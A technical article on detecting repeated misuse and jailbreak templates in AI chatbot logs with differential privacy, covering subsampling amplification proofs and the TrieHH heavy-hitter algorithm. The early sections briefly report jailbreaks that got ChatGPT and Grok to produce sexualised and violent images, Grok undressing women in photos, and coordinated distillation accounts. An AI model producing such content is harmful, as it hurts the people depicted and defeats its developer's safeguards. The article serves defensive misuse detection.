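# Finding repeated misuse in AI chat logs by random sampling: what differential privacy's subsampling results allow

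## What the developer wants to find, and what differential privacy promises

A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that an AI system produces something its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks spread as templates, with a slot for the forbidden request. Someone posts a template, other people copy it, change a few words and fill the slot, and many accounts may soon be sending versions of it. The developer wants to learn of this early enough for blocking the template or retraining the model to help. The evidence is in its chat logs, but those logs also contain everything else people type into the chatbot, which is a good reason for staff not to read them.

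Differential privacy is the standard mathematical framework for problems like this. It limits how much any one person's data can change the result of an analysis, and most methods do this by adding random noise to the result. A simpler idea is to draw a random sample of users, count what recurs among them and publish only that, on the theory that outsiders can't tell who was sampled. This works in some cases but gives no protection in others.

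### Why repeated prompts matter

In June 2026 the British security startup Mindgard slightly altered a prompt that people were already sharing as a joke, and got ChatGPT to make sexualised and violent images. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, the company added safeguards and told the broadcaster it had investigated "this trend", according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. A month later Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Mindgard had got similar results from SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok with the same jailbreak, though Grok refused when Axios' reporters tried it. OpenAI's logs presumably held many copies of the joke version, and perhaps some altered versions, before any journalist contacted the company.

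Sometimes repetition is the only sign of trouble. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) quotes a prompt that asks Claude, the company's model, to act as an expert data analyst. Nobody would flag that prompt on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, because rival laboratories were collecting the answers to train their own models. Repetition also reveals gaps in safety classifiers, the automatic filters that flag harmful chats, because a filter with a gap tends to miss the same kind of request repeatedly. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that a topic-clustering system found that the company's filters were missing some requests to translate harmful text.

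Outsiders can count misuse when the posts are public. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok to undress women in photographs. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, gathered 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that it had made for about 8,500 users. Even a crude tool like a word cloud was enough to show the pattern, with "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini" standing out in the image requests. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of the images. Outsiders can't see private chats, so the developer has to count misuse there.

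The developer counts misuse patterns. A misuse pattern is a harmful request or jailbreak template, reduced to a form that matches across users, for instance by blanking out the part of a template that each user fills in. A value that many people hold is called a frequent item, or a "heavy hitter" in the technical literature. The developer wants to find the frequent items among the misuse patterns while learning as little as possible about any particular person.

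### What else is in the logs

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated for research. A language model, which agreed with human reviewers on 94% of a 200-case check, found personal health information in about 21% of the conversations. Much of this information was mild, such as an age given with a question about exercise, but 3.6% of all conversations fell into the two highest risk levels, with stigmatised conditions or the names of local hospitals. The donors came through a crowdwork site, so the share may differ for other users, but it would have to be many times lower for the logs to be safe to browse.

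Removing identifying details from chat logs still leaves a good deal that can be inferred about the people in them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, took histories from the same number of donors in the same four countries, removed the messages in which people stated details such as their age, gender or religion, and asked an openly available model to guess those details from the rest. On a score where 1 is perfect, the model reached 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, though it did badly on age and misclassified half the women as men. The developer has no way of knowing how much could be inferred from the next batch of logs. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, likewise object that when systems rely on a language model to leave out private details, the protection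 is heuristic, hard to state formally, and may not hold up as models change.

### The definition

Differential privacy puts a number on the protection. Let M be an analysis with some randomness in it, and let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except for one person's data. Such a pair are called neighbouring datasets. In the form that Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

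Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose the analysis publishes "yes" if a certain template looks widespread and "no" if it does not, with some randomness built in. Maria has used the template. Without her data, the probability of "yes" would be 30%. Assume for now that δ is zero. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so adding Maria's data can raise the probability of "yes" to 33% at most, and someone who sees "yes" learns almost nothing about her. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.72, and the probability of "yes" can rise to about 74%. It cannot reach 82%, which is 30% times 2.72, because the inequality also applies to "no", whose probability cannot fall below 70% divided by 2.72, or about 26%. Steinke gives ε ≈ 1 as a typical choice, though its limit is much looser than the one for ε = 0.1.

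The other parameter, δ, is the amount by which an output's probability may exceed the e^ε bound. Some outputs could never occur without Maria's data, such as one that reproduces a message only she wrote. The probability of such an output without her data is zero, and multiplying by e^ε leaves it at zero, so its probability with her data can be at most δ. Steinke describes δ as a failure probability and suggests keeping it at one in a million or less.

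Under differential privacy, one person can barely change the result, so a pattern that only one person uses cannot reliably show up in it. The method can help the developer find a template that thousands of people copy, but the developer needs other safeguards to catch a lone user who asks for something terrible in their own words.

### One conversation or one person

The definition above covers "one person's data", but a developer can choose to protect something smaller. The privacy unit is whatever the guarantee protects: one conversation, one upload, or everything that one person has written. This choice determines which datasets count as neighbours in the formal definition. OpenDP's *The Local Model* explains this with a dataset of taxi trips. A guarantee for each person hides whether somebody took any taxis, while a guarantee for each trip hides any single trip but may reveal roughly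 how many that person took. The weaker, per-trip guarantee is tempting because it needs only a tenth of the noise for someone who takes up to ten trips.

For chat logs the gap is wider. The median donor in Zaman and Hoque's data had 75 conversations. Suppose a developer advertises ε = 0.1 with one conversation as the unit. Removing all of this donor's conversations from the dataset takes 75 steps, and each step may multiply a probability by e^0.1, so the guarantee for the whole person is only ε = 7.5, which allows a factor of about 1,800. The advertised figure is correct but of little use to that person. A guarantee for each account is closer to what people expect, though OpenDP points out that it weakens towards the per-conversation guarantee for anyone who keeps opening new accounts.

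### Repeated reports and later use

A developer looking for new jailbreaks will run the analysis every week, on largely the same people. The privacy losses add up by a rule called composition. If several analyses with independent randomness have guarantees ε₁, ε₂ and so on, then all their outputs together have a guarantee equal to the sum. Fifty-two weekly reports at ε = 0.1 come to ε = 5.2 over the year. Steinke proves that no smaller total is possible in general when δ is zero. Accepting a small δ allows smaller totals, because the worst case happens only if every random draw is unlucky in the same way.

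Exact statistics have no such accounting. Steinke gives the example of an employer who pays for staff health care and sees a regularly updated count of employees receiving prenatal care. If the count goes up by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer learns that she is pregnant, which neither count would have revealed alone.

Under the post-processing rule, further work that uses only a differentially private output leaves the guarantee unchanged. Staff can therefore discuss a differentially private list of patterns, compare it with jailbreaks published elsewhere, or have a language model summarise it. If an analyst goes back to the logs to find out who sent a pattern on the list, that is a new use of the raw data. Unless the developer counts it as another private analysis and adds its ε to the total, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

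### Why a minimum count is not enough

Many systems instead release only what at least k people or records share, a rule that is easier to explain than differential privacy. This rule is now often loosely called k-anonymity. With k = 50, a pattern stays hidden until 50 people use it. The rule seems to protect individuals because one person should be hard to pick out of a group of fifty.

Someone who knows that exactly 49 other people have used a template can tell from the report whether Maria has used it too, because the pattern appears only if she has. Her data therefore moves the probability of an output from 0 to 1. No value of ε allows this unless δ is 1, which is no guarantee at all. The threshold does help by keeping one-off sentences out of the report. Publishing the exact count next to the pattern makes matters worse, because someone who knows about all the other users can then tell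 whether Maria is included at any published count, not only at the threshold, as with the prenatal figures.

An attacker can supply the other 49 accounts by opening them and sending the template from each, so the attack doesn't require knowing about 49 strangers. In its post on the rival laboratories, Anthropic mentions a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Raising k from 50 to 500 adds very little protection against an opponent like that.

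### Where the data sits

None of this specifies who holds the raw conversations. In central analysis, the developer collects them and applies the privacy protection before sharing anything more widely. Users have to trust the developer to apply it properly and to keep the logs safe in the meantime.

In local analysis, each person's device adds the noise before sending anything. In the classic method, a device asked whether its owner has used a certain template flips a coin. On heads it sends the true answer, and on tails it flips again, sending "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The device therefore sends "yes" three times in four if its owner has used the template and one time in four otherwise. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. This guarantee holds even if the developer is dishonest or somebody intercepts the message.

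The coin flips make the count much less accurate. With ten million users, the developer can subtract the expected number of false answers and estimate how many people used the template, but the standard error of that estimate is about 2,700 people, so a template with a thousand users would be undetectable. A central count at the same ε needs noise with a standard deviation of between one and two. Coin flipping also works only for questions the developer already knows to ask, and a new jailbreak is by definition one that it has not yet seen.

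Federated analysis lies between the two. Conversations stay on the devices, each device computes a small contribution, such as a vote or a partial count, and the server combines the contributions, ideally seeing only their total. This reduces the data the developer holds, but it is not differential privacy by itself, because an exact total leaks the same information wherever it is computed. Most chatbot prompts also have to reach the developer's servers to get an answer, so keeping the analysis on people's phones gains little privacy if the servers keep a readable copy.

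### Three claims about sampling

People who recommend sampling for privacy may have any of three things in mind. They sound alike, and only two of them are true.

Sampling alone does not protect people. If staff read the chats of a random 1% of users, they will probably not read any given user's chats, but each user still runs a 1% risk of complete exposure. δ is therefore at least 0.01, ten thousand times the ceiling that Steinke suggests. Among ten million users, staff would read the chats of about 100,000.

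A differentially private analysis has a stronger guarantee when it runs on a random sample, provided that the sample stays secret. This theorem is known as amplification by subsampling. The analysis that runs on the sample, called the base mechanism, must still be private in its own right, which in practice usually means that it adds noise.

The boldest claim is that sampling plus a threshold is private without any noise. The developer draws people at random, counts the patterns among them, and reports only those that reach a minimum count τ. This can satisfy the full (ε, δ) definition if the developer matches τ to the sampling rate, caps what each person adds to the counts, and keeps the draw secret. With an ordinary minimum count, one person can determine whether a pattern is reported, but the random draw makes that person's effect uncertain. The noise-free guarantees need separate proofs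 because the amplification theorem only strengthens methods that are already private, and a count with a cutoff is not private on its own.

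## The amplification theorem: what a random sample adds

Suppose the developer already has a differentially private analysis, such as a noisy count of the people who have used a template. The amplification theorem gives exactly how much the privacy guarantee improves when the analysis is run on a random sample.

The theorem is simplest for Poisson sampling, in which the developer includes each person's data with probability p, independently of everyone else's. The developer then runs the base mechanism on the sample and publishes only the output. Steinke (2025), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, proves that if the base mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the addition or removal of one person's data, then the two steps together are (ε′, δ′)-differentially private, with

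ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = pδ

Sampling improves Maria's privacy for two reasons. Most of the time she isn't in the sample, so the output can't depend on her. When she is in it, outsiders don't know that, so the output is weaker evidence about her. This second benefit disappears if outsiders can find out who is in the sample.

### The proof

Let x be the dataset with Maria's data and x′ the same dataset without it. Take any set S of outputs, for example all reports that list a certain template. Let r be the probability that the sampled analysis gives an output in S when the dataset is x, and let q be the same probability for x′. Start by splitting r according to whether Maria is in the sample:

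r = (1 − p) × Pr[output in S, if Maria is out] + p × Pr[output in S, if Maria is in]

If Maria is left out, the sample is an ordinary Poisson sample from x′, so the first probability is q. This step requires people to be included independently, so that Maria's absence doesn't change anyone else's chance of being in the sample.

If she is in, the sample is a Poisson sample from x′ with Maria added. This step needs independence too, since her presence must not affect who else is there. Whoever the others are, adding Maria changes the base mechanism's input by one person, so the probability of S grows to at most e^ε times its old value plus δ. Averaging over all possible samples of the others gives at most e^ε q + δ for the second probability. Together,

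r ≤ (1 − p)q + p(e^ε q + δ) = (1 + p(e^ε − 1))q + pδ

This is the definition of differential privacy with the new ε′ and δ′. The definition must also hold with x and x′ swapped. The same split gives r ≥ (1 − p)q + pe^(−ε)(q − δ), and rearranging this gives the same ε′ and δ′, because (1 − p + pe^ε)(1 − p + pe^(−ε)) is at least 1.

Steinke's survey chapter gives a simple example of what goes wrong when users are not sampled independently. Suppose the developer makes a single random choice for everybody, including all users with probability 1% and nobody otherwise. Each person's chance of inclusion is still 1%, but if Maria is out, the sample is empty and looks nothing like a Poisson sample from x′. When the published count is around 5,000, outsiders can tell that the analysis covered everyone, including Maria, so her only protection is the base mechanism's ε. A developer could come close to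 this mistake by picking one of a hundred regional servers at random and analysing every user on it, since the language of the results may reveal the region.

### How much stronger the guarantee gets

With ε = 1 and p = 0.01, e^ε − 1 is 1.718, and 1% of that is 0.01718. The natural logarithm of 1.01718 is about 0.017, so ε falls from 1 to 0.017. If δ was one in a million, it becomes one in a hundred million. In the earlier example, ε = 1 allowed Maria's data to raise the probability of a "yes" from 30% to about 74%. With sampling, her data can raise it to 30.5% at most.

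The gain is much smaller when the base mechanism is weak:

| ε of the base mechanism | ε′ with a 10% sample | ε′ with a 1% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 7.70 | 5.40 |

For small ε, sampling multiplies ε by roughly p. For large ε, it only subtracts about ln(1/p), which is 4.6 for a 1% sample. Such a sample lowers a base mechanism's ε from 10 to 5.4, which still allows a probability to grow by a factor of about 220.

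The formula can't be improved without knowing more about the base mechanism. Suppose the base mechanism reports whether Maria is in the sample, using the coin flips described earlier. The report is correct three times in four, so ε is ln 3. If Maria's data is in the dataset and p is 1%, the probability of a "yes" is 0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.255. Without her data it is 0.25. The ratio is 1.02, which is exactly the maximum the theorem allows, 1 + 0.01 × (3 − 1).

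### The same theorem without noise

An exact count has only the empty guarantee, with ε = 0 and δ = 1. Putting these values into the theorem gives

ε′ = ln(1 + p(1 − 1)) = 0 and δ′ = p

This guarantee is very weak. At p = 0.01, it holds even if everyone in the sample is completely exposed, as when staff read the chats of 100,000 out of ten million users.

No proof could give a δ smaller than p for the exact count in the sample. Suppose Maria is the only person who has used a certain template. The count is then 1 with probability p, but it could never be 1 without her data, and δ must be at least the difference between those two probabilities.

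The developer could shrink the sample until p is small enough to be an acceptable δ. For a δ of one in a million, that leaves about ten people out of ten million, and a template that one user in a thousand has copied would appear in about one sample in a hundred. *The Adverse Effects of Omitting Records in Differential Privacy* (Miranda-Pascual, Parra-Arnau and Strufe, 2026) cites a stricter convention, by which δ should be less than one divided by the number of people in the dataset. Under that rule, the sample would contain less than one person on average. *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy* (Li, Qardaji and Su, 2011) rules out shrinking the sample this far, because its definition of privacy under sampling requires p to be larger than δ. Without that requirement, every algorithm would satisfy the definition, including one that publishes the whole sample.

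In *What Can We Learn Privately?*, Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008) describe running an ordinary learning algorithm on a random subset of examples as "very intuitive" but "not private in general". They made this method private for one problem, learning a rule about whether certain digits contain an odd number of ones, by having the algorithm sometimes refuse to answer, with carefully chosen probabilities. For counts, a threshold can similarly protect privacy by withholding numbers small enough for one person to stand out. The amplification theorem can't be used to prove this, because it doesn't account for how the random inclusion of other people blurs a large count.

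### From learning theory to training models

The amplification lemma was implicit in the work of Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, one of whom, Adam Smith, stated it explicitly in a 2009 blog post. In Smith's version, running an algorithm with ε = 1 on a random sample taken at rate p gives ε = 2p. Li and colleagues then proved the exact formula, which gives ε = 0.159 for a 10% sample instead of 0.2.

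Since then, amplification has mainly been used in training machine-learning models. At each training step, the software takes a small random batch of examples, calculates how the model should change to do better on them (the gradient), and adds noise to that calculation before updating the model. Without amplification, each step would have a weak privacy guarantee. Amplification strengthens it enough that the total privacy loss can stay reasonable over thousands of steps.

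*Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) replaced a collection of separate proofs with one general method. It covers Poisson sampling, samples of a fixed size, and sampling with replacement, in which the same person can be drawn more than once. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi also used the noisy membership question from the example with Maria to prove that the bounds for these kinds of sampling are the best possible. They were partly motivated by Apple's iOS and Google's Chrome, which collected data with privacy settings that users couldn't change. Someone who wanted more protection could get it by submitting only a random part of their data.

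Their analysis also shows that the sampling method has to match the definition of neighbouring datasets. If the developer always draws exactly 100,000 of ten million people, the formula still holds with p = 0.01, but neighbouring datasets must then differ by replacing one person's data with another's, because when Maria is left out of a fixed-size sample, somebody else has to take her place. The definition matters when comparing figures, because a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a person becomes 2ε for replacing one.

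Software often doesn't sample the way the proofs assume. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026) note in *Counting on Dummies* that many training systems shuffle the data and work through it in order, which can give much weaker guarantees than Poisson sampling. They also point out that the usual theorems assume nobody learns the size of the sample. A server that collects contributions from many devices can count them, and a report "based on 100,217 sampled users" reveals the size to its readers. The size of such a sample varies by a few hundred from draw to draw, so one person is hard to detect from it, but the theorem no longer applies as stated. Feldman and colleagues propose adding a random number of blank contributions so that the visible total is itself private.

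### What the sample costs in accuracy

Because sampling strengthens the privacy guarantee, the developer can add less noise. If the developer wants ε = 1 overall and samples 1% of people, the base mechanism can run at ε = 5.15, because by the theorem sampling lowers that to 1. This doesn't necessarily make the published count more accurate, since sampling adds error too.

Steinke's post on amplification compares running the Laplace mechanism, which adds noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero, on a full dataset and on a random sample. Suppose the developer wants to know what share of n people have used a template. Running the mechanism on everyone gives a mean squared error of 2/(ε²n²). Running it on a random fraction p of them, with less noise so that the overall ε is the same, gives at most about 1/(pn) + 2/(ε²n²) when ε is very small. The error from the noise is the same in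 both cases. The extra 1/(pn) is ordinary sampling error, as in an opinion poll, and in return the developer processes only a fraction p of the data.

For misuse counts, sampling can cause far more error than the added noise. If 10,000 of ten million people have used a template, a noisy count of everyone at ε = 1 has a standard error of about 1.4 people. A 1% sample contains about 100 of the template's users, give or take 10, and scaling up by 100 gives an estimate of 10,000, give or take about 1,000. The noise contributes only about 27 people to that error. A 10% error may not matter to a developer who only wants to know that the template exists, but a sample can miss rarer templates entirely. A template with 100 users would be missing from about 37% of samples.

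That noise of 27 people is still about 19 times the noise in the full count, so the two are not really equal in this example. Steinke (2025), in *Limits of Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, explains that they are close only when ε is about as small as p. If ε is at most c times p, the sampled version needs at most c/ln(1 + c) times as much noise as the full one. For c = 2, that is a factor of 1.8. With ε = 1 and p = 0.01, c is 100 and the limit is about 22, close to the actual 19.

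Experiments support this. Miranda-Pascual and colleagues ran standard private methods with and without sampling at equal privacy, on three public databases of between about 1,000 and 67,000 records. The sampled versions were less accurate at calculating averages, finding the most common value and grouping similar records. The second task is the closest to a search for frequent items, and they measured how often each method picked the wrong value. Deleting some records with higher probability than others, as older anonymisation techniques do with outliers, rarely did better than uniform sampling. A chatbot's logs are far larger than these databases, and the loss there may be too small to matter for a very common template, but sampling still doesn't give better counts for the same ε.

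The better reason to sample is cost. Turning each conversation into countable misuse patterns may take a call to a language model, and a 1% sample cuts the cost of those calls by about 99%. The software also handles far fewer people's conversations.

### Repeated samples

The ε and δ values of sampled analyses add up just as they do for unsampled ones, provided that each analysis uses a fresh sample and fresh noise. Without sampling, fifty-two weekly reports with a base mechanism of ε = 1 would total ε = 52. If each report draws its own 1% sample, the total is 52 × 0.017, or about 0.89.

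Reusing one sample all year loses nearly all of this benefit. The 52 reports then amount to a single analysis of that sample with ε = 52, which the theorem reduces only to about 47. If Maria is in the sample, she is in it every week, and the evidence about her accumulates.

Li and colleagues give a small example of how protection that depends on what an outsider doesn't know can fail. One report reveals only whether the number of people in a dataset is odd or even. A second report gives the same answer if Maria's data is absent and the opposite answer if it is present. Neither report alone reveals anything about her to an outsider who doesn't know the total, but comparing the two reveals whether she is in the dataset. If an algorithm is private only because of sampling, they advise running it just once on any sample and drawing a new sample for each further run.

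A fresh sample doesn't help if staff simply read it. With a new 1% sample every week, the chance that Maria is in at least one over a year is 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41%. Among ten million users, staff would see the chats of about four million.

With noise, simple addition overstates the total privacy loss over many reports, because it uses the worst-case loss for every report. Steinke's survey chapter describes a more exact method, Rényi differential privacy, which tracks how the privacy loss is distributed across possible outputs instead of recording only its maximum. For Gaussian noise and small samples, the total ε then grows roughly with p times the square root of the number of reports, so four times as many reports give about twice the ε.

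The same square root determines how large a sample should be. If 52 reports share a total ε of about 1, each gets about 1/√52, or 0.14, ignoring constant factors. By the rule in Steinke's post on limits, a sample of one person in seven would then need only about 1.4 times as much noise as an analysis of everyone, while a 1% sample would need about five times as much. The same problem arises on a larger scale in model training, where batches are usually a tiny fraction of the data, and people who train models with differential privacy have found that larger batches give better results.

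## TrieHH: finding common words by sampled votes, one letter at a time

The amplification theorem needs a base mechanism that is already private. *Federated Heavy Hitters Discovery with Differential Privacy* (Zhu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm, TrieHH, that doesn't need one. It collects votes from randomly chosen users, drops whatever gets fewer than τ votes and adds no noise, yet it satisfies the full (ε, δ) definition. A trie is a tree in which every path down from the root spells a string, and HH stands for heavy hitters. The intended use was a phone keyboard that learns new words from its users. Google later built other systems for this task on its Gboard keyboard.

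### How the voting works

Suppose each user holds a single word, with a "$" added to mark its end. In every round the server draws a fixed number m of users at random and sends them the prefixes that have survived so far. A user votes only if their word starts with one of these prefixes, and the vote is for that prefix plus the word's next letter. The server keeps only the extended prefixes that get at least τ votes, then draws a new sample for the next letter. When a round adds no prefixes, the algorithm stops and returns the strings that end in "$".

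Zhu and colleagues give an example with 20 users. Four hold "sun", four hold "moon", three hold "star", and the other nine each hold a word that nobody else has. Each round draws ten users, and τ is 2.

| Round | Prefixes with at least two votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | s, m |
| 2 | st, su, mo |
| 3 | sta, sun, moo |
| 4 | sun$, moon |
| 5 | moon$ |
| 6 | none, so the algorithm stops |

"Star" drops out in round 4 because that draw included fewer than two of its three users. It had a better chance in the first round, when people with "sun" also voted for "s". In each later round, only its own three users could vote for it, and a draw of half of all users has exactly a 50% chance of including at least two of them. A longer word has to pass more of these rounds.

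Each user in a draw reveals at most one letter beyond a prefix the server already has. A cryptographic protocol can also add up the votes so that the server receives only the totals. But the privacy guarantee covers only the finished tree. While building it, the server still receives totals below τ, and users have to trust it to discard them.

### The privacy theorem

Let n be the number of users and L the length of the longest word. Zhu and colleagues prove that TrieHH is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

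ε = L × ln(1 / (1 − mτ/n)) and δ = (τ − 2) / ((τ − 3) × τ!)

where τ! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to τ. The theorem requires τ to lie between 4 and √n, and m to lie between √n and n/(τ + 1). When the sample is small, ε is roughly the length times the sampling rate times the threshold.

For a million users, words of up to ten letters and ε = 2, the paper's settings are τ = 15 and about 12,080 votes a round, which is 1.2% of users. This keeps δ below 1/n², or one in a trillion. A developer who accepts a δ of one in 300 million can use τ = 12 and about 15,100 votes.

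The proof considers how many people hold each prefix of Maria's word. With these settings, a prefix with 82 holders gets about one vote per round on average. The chance that it gets 15 is about 1/15!, or less than one in a trillion. The proof includes this chance in δ. It has to do so only once, however long the word is, because a word can reach later rounds only by passing the first round in which its prefix is rare.

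If more people hold the prefix, Maria's vote matters less. It decides the result only when the draw includes her and exactly 14 other holders. For every draw like that, there are similar draws in which one of the many other holders takes her place and the prefix passes without her. Counting these draws shows that if k other people hold the prefix, adding Maria multiplies its chance of passing by at most

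1 + τ / (k − τ + 1)

The worst case is just above the line between rare and popular, where k is about 82 and the factor is about 1.22. Over ten rounds, the factors multiply to about 7.4, which is e², so ε is 2.

This also explains why a higher threshold increases ε but makes δ much smaller. Near the dividing line, a prefix reaches a high threshold only if the sample happens to include unusually many of its holders, and one extra holder raises the chance of that by a larger proportion.

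The sample has a fixed size because Zhu and colleagues wanted to use existing federated-learning systems, which can't easily handle large swings in the number of participants. The proof replaces Maria's word with an empty one instead of removing her, as fixed-size sampling requires.

The detection size is the number of people who must share a pattern for it to have about an even chance of being reported. With these settings, it is about 1,750 out of a million for a word that needs all ten rounds. A word with 1,242 holders would get 15 votes in an average round, but it needs at least 15 in all ten. Real words are often easier to detect than this worst case, because people who hold other words with the same opening letters also vote for the shared prefixes.

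### The Twitter experiment

Zhu and colleagues tested TrieHH on Sentiment140, a collection of 1.6 million tweets by more than 650,000 people. When each user held all the words in their tweets, the algorithm found nearly all of the 200 most common words at ε = 4, with δ below five in a billion.

Finding words like "the" and "you" is not very useful, so another test, closer to the intended use, excluded every word in a dictionary of more than 260,000 entries. The dataset was six million words drawn from the rest according to how common each word was, and each simulated user held one. TrieHH found spellings such as "b/c" and "ya'll", emoticons, hashtags and the usernames of celebrities.

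The TrieHH paper compares its method with one that Apple had published for the same task. In Apple's method, each device picks a two-letter fragment of its word, tags it with a short hash of the whole word (a code computed from the word's letters), and adds noise before sending anything. The server finds the most common fragments at each position and joins those with matching tags. The number of fragments the server keeps is adjustable.

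| Method | Recall, ε = 1 | Precision, ε = 1 | Recall, ε = 4 | Precision, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrieHH | 0.65 | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Apple's method, 20 fragments kept | 0.16 | 0.875 | 0.196 | 0.96 |
| Apple's method, 80 fragments kept | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.245 | 0.37 |

Recall here is the share of the 50 most common words that each method found. TrieHH found three to four times as many as Apple's method. TrieHH's perfect precision is expected, because it adds no noise and can only return strings that people voted for.

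The comparison leaves out one advantage of Apple's method, which is that each device's privacy guarantee holds even against the server. TrieHH gives no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues matched the two methods on the guarantee for the final result, and at ε = 1 this let each device in Apple's method use a local ε of 5.31. That local guarantee is weak, since changing a device's data can change the probability of a given report by a factor of up to about 200. The experiment therefore shows how much accuracy a developer can gain if users trust its server to count votes and discard the small totals.

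Both methods did worse on long words. Several of the most common words outside the dictionary were long usernames, and the scores dipped when the test included them.

### From words to prompts

A jailbreak template can easily run to 1,000 characters. Because ε is proportional to L, making the string a hundred times longer cuts the number of votes allowed at the same ε to about a hundredth. With a million users, ε = 2 and τ = 15, the server could draw only about 133 users per round. The theorem requires at least √n, or 1,000, and with that many votes, strings can have at most 132 characters at ε = 2.

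The lower limit on m seems to be there to make the proof easier, and it could probably be relaxed. Relaxing it wouldn't help much, because getting 15 votes out of 133 requires about 11% of all users to hold the same template.

With 100 million users, the theorem applies again, though only just. Keeping δ below 1/n² requires τ = 19, and the server can draw about 10,516 users per round. A template shared by about 180,700 users then gets 19 votes in an average round, so it passes each round just over half the time. That is still far too few users, because the template must pass 1,000 rounds. To have an even chance of passing them all, it must be shared by about 343,000 users.

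Longer steps reduce the number of rounds. The table gives the results for the same 1,000-character template, with 100 million users, ε = 2 and τ = 19:

| What each vote adds | Rounds | Votes per round | Detection size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character | 1,000 | 10,500 | 343,000 |
| Five characters, about one short word | 200 | 52,400 | 63,000 |
| Fifty characters | 20 | 501,000 | 5,500 |
| A hash of the whole template | 1 | 4.55 million | 410 |

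The theorem doesn't depend on how many different symbols exist, so in theory the longest step is always best. In practice, the server may have to keep a count for every possible extension of every surviving prefix. Chadha, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Detection using Federated Analytics*, tested TrieHH on words from 1.6 million Reddit users, with one word per user. It found 142 words when adding one letter per round, 261 with two letters, and 355 with three. With four letters it found only 135, because their system could handle only ten million candidates at a time and had to drop prefixes.

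Hashing the whole template keeps each vote short, but the server then gets only a common hash, not the template's text. It can compare that hash with the hashes of known jailbreaks, but this doesn't help with a new one. Changing a single comma also changes the hash, so the edited copy counts as a different template.

The first of these problems largely disappears for a chatbot developer. TrieHH goes letter by letter so that a phone need not send a whole word to the server, but a developer that already holds the prompts can count each complete template as one symbol and report its text directly. *Sample and Threshold Differential Privacy* (Cormode and Bharadwaj, 2021) introduces TrieHH++, a version that also releases counts. It likewise notes that the factor L can be dropped if the aim is only to find the frequent items.

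Edited copies remain a problem however long the steps are, because two versions of a template share a path in the prefix tree only up to their first difference. If the slot for the forbidden request comes at the end, TrieHH can still return the long opening as an unfinished prefix, which Zhu and colleagues point out may be useful. If the slot comes in the first sentence, the votes split among the different requests and TrieHH never counts the rest of the template. The developer would have to blank out the slots and remove small differences in wording before the voting starts.

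### People with many prompts

When users have many words each, TrieHH has every sampled user pick one at random, with probability proportional to how often they use it, and vote with that word. Each person casts at most one vote per round, so the theorem's privacy guarantee covers everything that person has written.

The drawback is that rare items are seldom picked. If everybody had 75 conversations, like the median donor in Zaman and Hoque's data, and used a jailbreak in only one of them, each person would have a 1 in 75 chance of picking the jailbreak. The smallest detection size in the table would then rise from 410 to about 31,000.

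Chadha and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied better ways for a device to choose which word to vote for. They used Reddit comments from December 2017, with an average of 379 different words per person, and set ε = 1. It helped to have the device pick only among words that start with a surviving prefix, so that no vote was wasted. It also helped to give each of those words the same chance, however often the person used it, because this left more votes for moderately common words.

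A third change, the deny list, suits misuse discovery particularly well. The server sends devices a list of known items, which they skip when choosing what to report. With a list of 2,000 popular words from Twitter, the method found 2.1 times as many frequent words. The team also tested it without outside data by running the search twice and using the first run's results as the deny list for the second. This found 1.22 times as many words as a single run, even though the two runs shared one privacy budget. A developer could put last month's jailbreaks on the list, so that people who use both an old and a new template vote for the new one.

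Chadha and colleagues' own algorithm also searches letter by letter, but each device adds noise to its vote and the server sees only the sum. It found 3.2 times as many frequent words as TrieHH in a test that gave both algorithms the improved selection. Chadha and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling error. With τ = 10 and twelve rounds, TrieHH could draw only 0.79% of users at a time, and the error from such a small sample was larger than the error from the noise. Central methods, in which a trusted server adds the noise, did better than both.

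In most of these runs, between 30% and 45% of the strings the noisy algorithm reported were false, meaning that no device had chosen them. TrieHH returns no such strings. A developer could probably discard many of the false strings on sight, but reviewing each one takes time.

### Long searches with noise

The heavy penalty for length comes from combining many rounds with small samples. Lebeda and colleagues' *Lumberjack* (2026), a paper on random forests, a machine-learning method, describes a simple baseline that avoids this penalty. The server moves down the tree, adds Gaussian noise to each count and follows only the branches whose noisy count passes the threshold. Every round uses everyone's data. One person affects one count per level, so the noise grows with the square root of the number of levels.

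For 1,000 levels, with ε = 2 and δ at one in 10¹⁶, the noise has a standard deviation of about 140 people. The developer could set the threshold ten standard deviations above zero, and a template shared by 2,000 people would still almost certainly pass every level, compared with the 343,000 people TrieHH needed.

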